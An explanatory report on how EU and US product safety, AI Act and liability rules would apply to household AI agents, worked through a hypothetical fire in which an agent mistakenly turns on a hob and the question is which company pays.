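Some unsafe commands will get past every safeguard, and one may start a fire. Safety rules determine what companies must do before they sell an agent or an appliance, and liability law determines who pays after an accident. Most household agents fall outside the strictest part of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, so product rules and liability law matter more in the home than the Act does.

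### When the AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put AI systems on the EU market, even if they are based elsewhere (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. The provider of such a system, usually its developer, must manage its risks, document it, and design it to keep logs and let people oversee it.

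A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring. An ordinary home assistant isn't on that list, although one that inferred residents' emotions from their voices could be. A system can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an independent body to check the product before sale.

A safety component is meant to prevent or reduce danger, or is one whose failure would endanger people or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to exclude AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

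The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives two examples from home heating. AI that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. AI that learns when a household wants heating is not a safety component if the worst result is discomfort or a higher bill. The Commission expects most AI in smart appliances to fall outside the definition, but says door locks, thermostats and child locks may be exceptions, depending on their design and likely users. A thermostat that could leave a frail person without heat in freezing weather would be a good candidate for an exception.

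The requirement for an independent check excludes more systems. Under the Commission's draft, a product still meets this requirement if the only way its maker can skip the check is by following official standards. But a Wi-Fi hob falls under the EU's law on radio equipment, which lets makers assess electrical safety themselves without following those standards. The Omnibus adds that a check required only because of radio interference doesn't count.

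| What the AI does | Could its failure injure someone? | Independent safety check? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets heating times from the household's habits | Usually not | Usually not | Not high-risk |
| Controls combustion in a gas boiler | Yes | Yes | High-risk |
| Turns on a Wi-Fi electric hob | Yes | No | Probably not high-risk |
| Turns on a gas hob | Yes | Yes | Probably high-risk |

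The AI Act builds on older product laws, which treat gas and electric hobs differently. An AI system built into a hob could therefore be classed as high-risk if the hob burns gas but not if it is electric, although either could start a fire.

An agent from another company is harder to classify, because a safety component has to be part of a product or intended to become part of one. Under the European Commission's draft, an add-on or a remote service can qualify. Much depends on how the provider describes the agent. If a company presents its agent as suitable for almost anything, the Commission would count foreseeable high-risk uses as part of the agent's purpose. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements showed the agent lighting a gas hob.

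These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, before the Omnibus was final.

Hospital agents are more likely to be high-risk, because most medical software in class IIa or above needs an independent check. The AI Act leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle law.

### The new dates

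Duties for high-risk AI were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need in order to show compliance were late. The Omnibus moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The new exclusion for convenience functions also applies from August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

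Products already on sale get a further exemption. If a company lawfully sells a single unit of a product model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model afterwards unless it significantly changes the design. A maker could launch a gas hob with an AI controller in July 2028 and sell it unchanged for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption is less useful for an agent that runs on a company's servers. If regulators treat a new language model as a significant change, an agent that gets one every six months will soon lose its exemption.

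### What the model's provider owes

Companies that develop general-purpose models have had their own duties since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus left them in place, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains. They must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. None of these duties requires testing whether the model confuses household appliances, such as a heater and a hob.

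The duties become more specific when another company uses the model in a high-risk system. The model's provider and that company must then agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. Suppose a care company makes a general assistant responsible for shutting off a gas hob when a resident with dementia leaves the room. If that makes the assistant high-risk, the care company takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must tell the care company about known limitations and ways the assistant can fail, unless the provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

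Supervision depends partly on who made the model. The EU's AI Office supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which seems to include Gemini for Home. Alexa+ uses Anthropic's models as well as Amazon's own, so national authorities may be responsible for at least part of it. But the AI Office doesn't supervise AI related to regulated products, and smart speakers are regulated as radio equipment. Authorities may have to settle which of them is in charge before they can investigate either assistant.

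Whatever their risk class, assistants launched since 2 August 2026 must make clear to people that they are dealing with AI.

### Can anyone oversee an agent that acts all day?

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, notice problems, override their output and stop them. Suppose an agent adjusts heating, blinds, lights and appliances 30 times an hour for 16 hours a day. Checking each of those 480 actions for ten seconds would take 80 minutes a day, longer than most people would be willing to spend.

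But the Act doesn't require approval of every action. For heating, it could be enough for the household to set a temperature range and have a way to switch the agent off. A hob would also need a fixed limit or a physical button, since a stop button in an app can't help someone who doesn't know the hob is on.

The oversight duty also fits a hospital better than a home. A hospital that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A householder using an agent privately has no such duty under the Act and may be asleep when the agent does something. Most household agents aren't high-risk anyway, so their makers can decide how much control to offer.

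### Product rules that reach the home

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law of 2024, sets security requirements for products that connect to other devices or networks. Makers must deal with vulnerabilities and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. General-purpose smart-home assistants, door locks and security cameras are among the "important" products that face stricter checks. As adopted, the law required companies to report exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026 and to meet most other requirements from 11 December 2027.

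This law mainly protects against attackers. It could cover a flaw that lets an attacker open the windows by planting text, if regulators regard that flaw as a vulnerability. It is poorly suited to a case where a model turns on the hob in response to "warm up the kitchen", because no attacker is involved.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which was due to apply from 20 January 2027, covers products such as robot lawnmowers and motorised garage doors but excludes most household appliances. The Omnibus made the regulation, rather than the AI Act, the main source of rules for AI in machinery. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI that apply by 2 August 2028. Makers of general-purpose household robots will have to work out whether their product is a machine or an appliance.

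The most relevant rules for the hob, though much less well known, are the clauses on remote operation in IEC 60335-1, the general international safety standard for household appliances. Unless remote use is free of hazards, someone must first switch the appliance to remote mode by hand, and the appliance must show that it is in that mode. Its own controls take priority over remote ones. If the hob follows this standard and nobody has enabled remote mode, the mistaken command does nothing.

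The United Kingdom has had binding security rules for connected consumer devices since April 2024. Makers can't use the same default password on every device, and they must provide a contact for reporting flaws and state how long security updates will last. The United States communications regulator adopted a voluntary label for secure devices, the Cyber Trust Mark, in 2024.

Rules specific to agents are also voluntary so far. Singapore published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. According to Kroehl, it calls for each agent to have a verifiable digital identity and a record of who authorised its actions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agent standards in February. According to a related NIST paper, organisations often run agents under generic accounts, with no separate identity or controls.

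| Rule | Status | Would it stop the mistaken hob command? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding in the EU | Only if an attacker exploited a security flaw |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding in the EU | No, because it excludes household hobs |
| IEC 60335-1 | Voluntary, but makers use it to show that they meet safety law | Yes, if remote mode is off |
| UK device security rules | Binding in the UK | No |
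| US Cyber Trust Mark | Voluntary | No |
| Singapore's framework and NIST's work | Voluntary | Probably not, but they could help identify the agent |

### The hob fire under EU law

Suppose the agent's command gets through and the tea towel catches fire. Three different companies supply the agent, the home platform and the hob. The householder connected the agent, switched the hob to remote mode and left the towel on it. The fire causes €30,000 of damage to the householder's kitchen and burns an overnight guest, whose injuries warrant €40,000 in compensation.

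The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*), and it applies to products placed on the market after that date (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). If the hob went on the market in 2024 and the agent in 2027, the old rules would apply to the hob and the new rules to the agent. The rest of this example assumes that the new rules apply to every product.

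Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

**The agent's developer.** Software counts as a product, even when it runs on a remote server. An AI developer counts as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) notes. The guest can argue that nobody expects a request for warmth to turn on a hob at full power. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption. The developer may reply that language models sometimes misinterpret requests and that it warned its users. The warning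 is relevant to what people can expect, but it is a weak answer to a guest who never saw it. The developer would also struggle to argue that science could not have revealed the defect, since language models are well known to make such mistakes.

The platform's operator will say that it delivered the command exactly as it received it. The guest can reply that the software should have held a command to start an unattended hob. If the platform already stops outside agents from unlocking doors, the operator has the means to block other dangerous commands. The software can itself be a product, or it can be a "related service", a digital service that another product needs for one of its functions, such as remote control.

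**The hob's maker** should expect some wrong commands if it invites customers to connect agents. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will connect to the hob. A hob that starts remotely at full power without detecting a pan would be hard to defend. If it also breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent fires, the court must presume that it is defective. The maker may also be liable for a faulty related service that it approved.

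**The householder.** The directive doesn't make private users liable, so any claim the guest made against the householder would come under national negligence law. Householders' own conduct can reduce the compensation they receive. If a court put 20% of the blame on the householder, the €30,000 claim would fall to €24,000.

The guest's €40,000 would not fall, because a liable company owes an injured person the same amount even if a third party contributed to the harm. If two or three of the companies are liable, the guest can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then try to recover part of it from the others. This is a considerable advantage for someone who can't tell which company's software went wrong.

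### The same fire in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so the result would depend on where the fire happened. The guest could bring a negligence claim against all four parties, which requires proof that each failed to take reasonable care. A well-known test comes from a 1947 case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A failure to take a precaution is negligent if

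B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose mistaken hob commands cause 20 fires a year in a million homes on one platform, with an average loss of $50,000. The expected loss (P × L) is then $1 per home per year. If blocking remote hob starts would cost 40 cents per home (B), including the inconvenience to customers, the platform should have blocked them.

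The same test could count against the householder, who could have moved the towel in a few seconds. But people often leave towels on a cold hob, and the danger is much less obvious if they don't know an agent can turn it on.

The guest could also sue under strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. In many states, someone who claims a design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Requiring a button press on the hob would be a cheap and familiar alternative.

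It is uncertain whether an agent is a "product", because American law traditionally used that word for physical goods. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The court never made a final ruling on the point. A misdirected hob command looks more like a design fault than an expression of ideas, so the agent's developer would have trouble using that distinction as a defence. California has also barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously.

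Who pays can differ sharply between states. Suppose the guest's damages are $40,000, and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the agent's developer, 20% to the platform, 10% to the hob maker and 20% to the householder. In a state where each party pays only its own share, the developer owes $20,000, the platform $8,000, the hob maker $4,000 and the householder $8,000. If the developer is a bankrupt start-up, the guest may lose that $20,000. Some other states would let the guest collect the full $40,000 from one of the other parties.

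### Logs, updates and terms of use

The claims against the three companies depend on records that the guest doesn't have.

| Record | Who is likely to hold it | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| The spoken request and its transcript | The agent's developer | Whether anyone asked for the hob |
| The tool call and the model version | The agent's developer | Whether the model chose the wrong device |
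| The account, the call and any safety check | The platform | Whether the platform changed, held or simply passed on the command |
| Remote commands and button presses | The hob's maker | Whether software or a person turned the hob on |

If the developer's log shows a call to a heater and the hob's log shows a command to start, the error probably happened at the platform. Without the hob's log, the householder might be blamed for turning a knob and forgetting about it. Even a few seconds' difference between the companies' clocks could make it hard to match a command with the right request.

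Under the EU directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has, so it helps less when the company has deleted the evidence or never collected it. The injured person may then have to rely on another presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

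Injured people normally have three years to claim under the directive, but Google can keep most device history for only 60 days. If the guest contacts a lawyer after three months, that record may be gone. Keeping every household record for three years would seriously intrude on privacy, but keeping only commands to hobs, heaters and locks would intrude far less and preserve much of the useful evidence.

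Model updates make it harder to reconstruct what happened. If the developer replaces the model a week after the fire, investigators may not be able to test the one that sent the command. The log therefore needs to record the exact version of the model, and the developer needs to preserve that version once it knows of a serious accident. Even then, the same model may respond differently when investigators repeat the request.

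Companies also remain responsible for software that they can still update. If a later update made the hob dangerous, or its maker failed to supply an update needed for safety, the maker can't escape liability under the directive by showing that the hob was safe when it left the factory. A better version released after the fire doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective. American courts similarly restrict the use of later improvements as evidence of fault, so that companies aren't afraid to fix a dangerous product.

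Terms of use protect a company less than their wording may suggest. Google tells customers that routines are only for convenience, but EU law doesn't let a company use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person under the directive. In the United States, terms may require the account holder to use private arbitration instead of a court, but they are much less likely to bind a guest who never accepted them. Clear instructions can still help a company, because they affect what counts as reasonable use. A warning such as "keep the hob clear while remote mode is on" would be more useful, both in court and to the person using the hob, than a general statement that AI can make mistakes.

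### Why household accidents may go uncounted

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or serious damage to property. They usually have 15 days to report after learning of an incident. Because most household agents aren't high-risk, even a fatal fire involving one might not require a report under these rules. If the agent's underlying model counts as one of the most capable, its developer must separately report serious incidents, but may never learn of one in a single home.

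General product safety law fills part of the gap. In the EU, manufacturers must report accidents in which their products caused death or serious harm to health. American companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Both systems work best when it is clear which product failed. This can be unclear when an agent controls a hob, because the hob's maker may see that the hob correctly followed a command, while the agent's developer sees a successful tool call.

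Fire investigators may not think to ask about an agent either. Suppose agents wrongly turn on 1,000 hobs in a year. Residents switch off 900 in time, 95 ruin a towel or a pan, and five burn someone badly. If investigators trace two of those five to an agent and record the others as "hob left on", the official figures will show two accidents involving agents. The companies could learn much more about the fault from the 995 less serious events, many of which they could find by looking for hobs that someone switched off soon after an agent turned them on.

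### Proposals for reform

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have helped people who had to prove fault by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a breach of duty caused the AI's harmful output. Critics thought it would add complexity on top of the AI Act and the new product liability rules. The withdrawal makes fairly little difference to the hob fire, since product liability already gives the guest strong claims against three companies. The directive would have mattered more where a business used a sound product carelessly, for example if a care company let an agent control the hob of a resident with dementia.

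A stricter proposal would make operators of dangerous AI systems pay for the harm those systems cause, regardless of fault, and require them to insure against it. The European Parliament called for such a regime for high-risk AI in 2020. Victims would get paid without a long dispute over software, and insurers could charge less for agents with better safeguards. But insurers would need accident data to set fair prices, little of which exists. The cost could also keep small companies out of the market, or make agents too expensive for disabled people who depend on them. If "operator" included private householders, many would take on a risk they can't assess.

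The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. This would settle whether an agent is a product and give claimants in every state the same minimum protection. Opponents of such laws argue that they would encourage lawsuits over unavoidable mistakes and slow down useful products. That objection has some force for a chatbot that gives a poor answer, but less for an agent that controls a hob, because a physical button can prevent the harm even if the model can't avoid the mistake.

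Better incident reporting would help under any of these liability rules. Regulators could require companies to report accidents and near misses involving household agents, as aviation authorities do for aircraft. Companies would object to the cost and to giving claimants a list of their failures, and a duty that covered every minor error, such as turning on the wrong lamp, would make the important reports hard to find. A narrower duty could cover only devices that can cause a fire, flood or poisoning, or lock someone in. Companies would also have to report how many commands their agents sent to those devices, so that regulators could calculate a failure rate.
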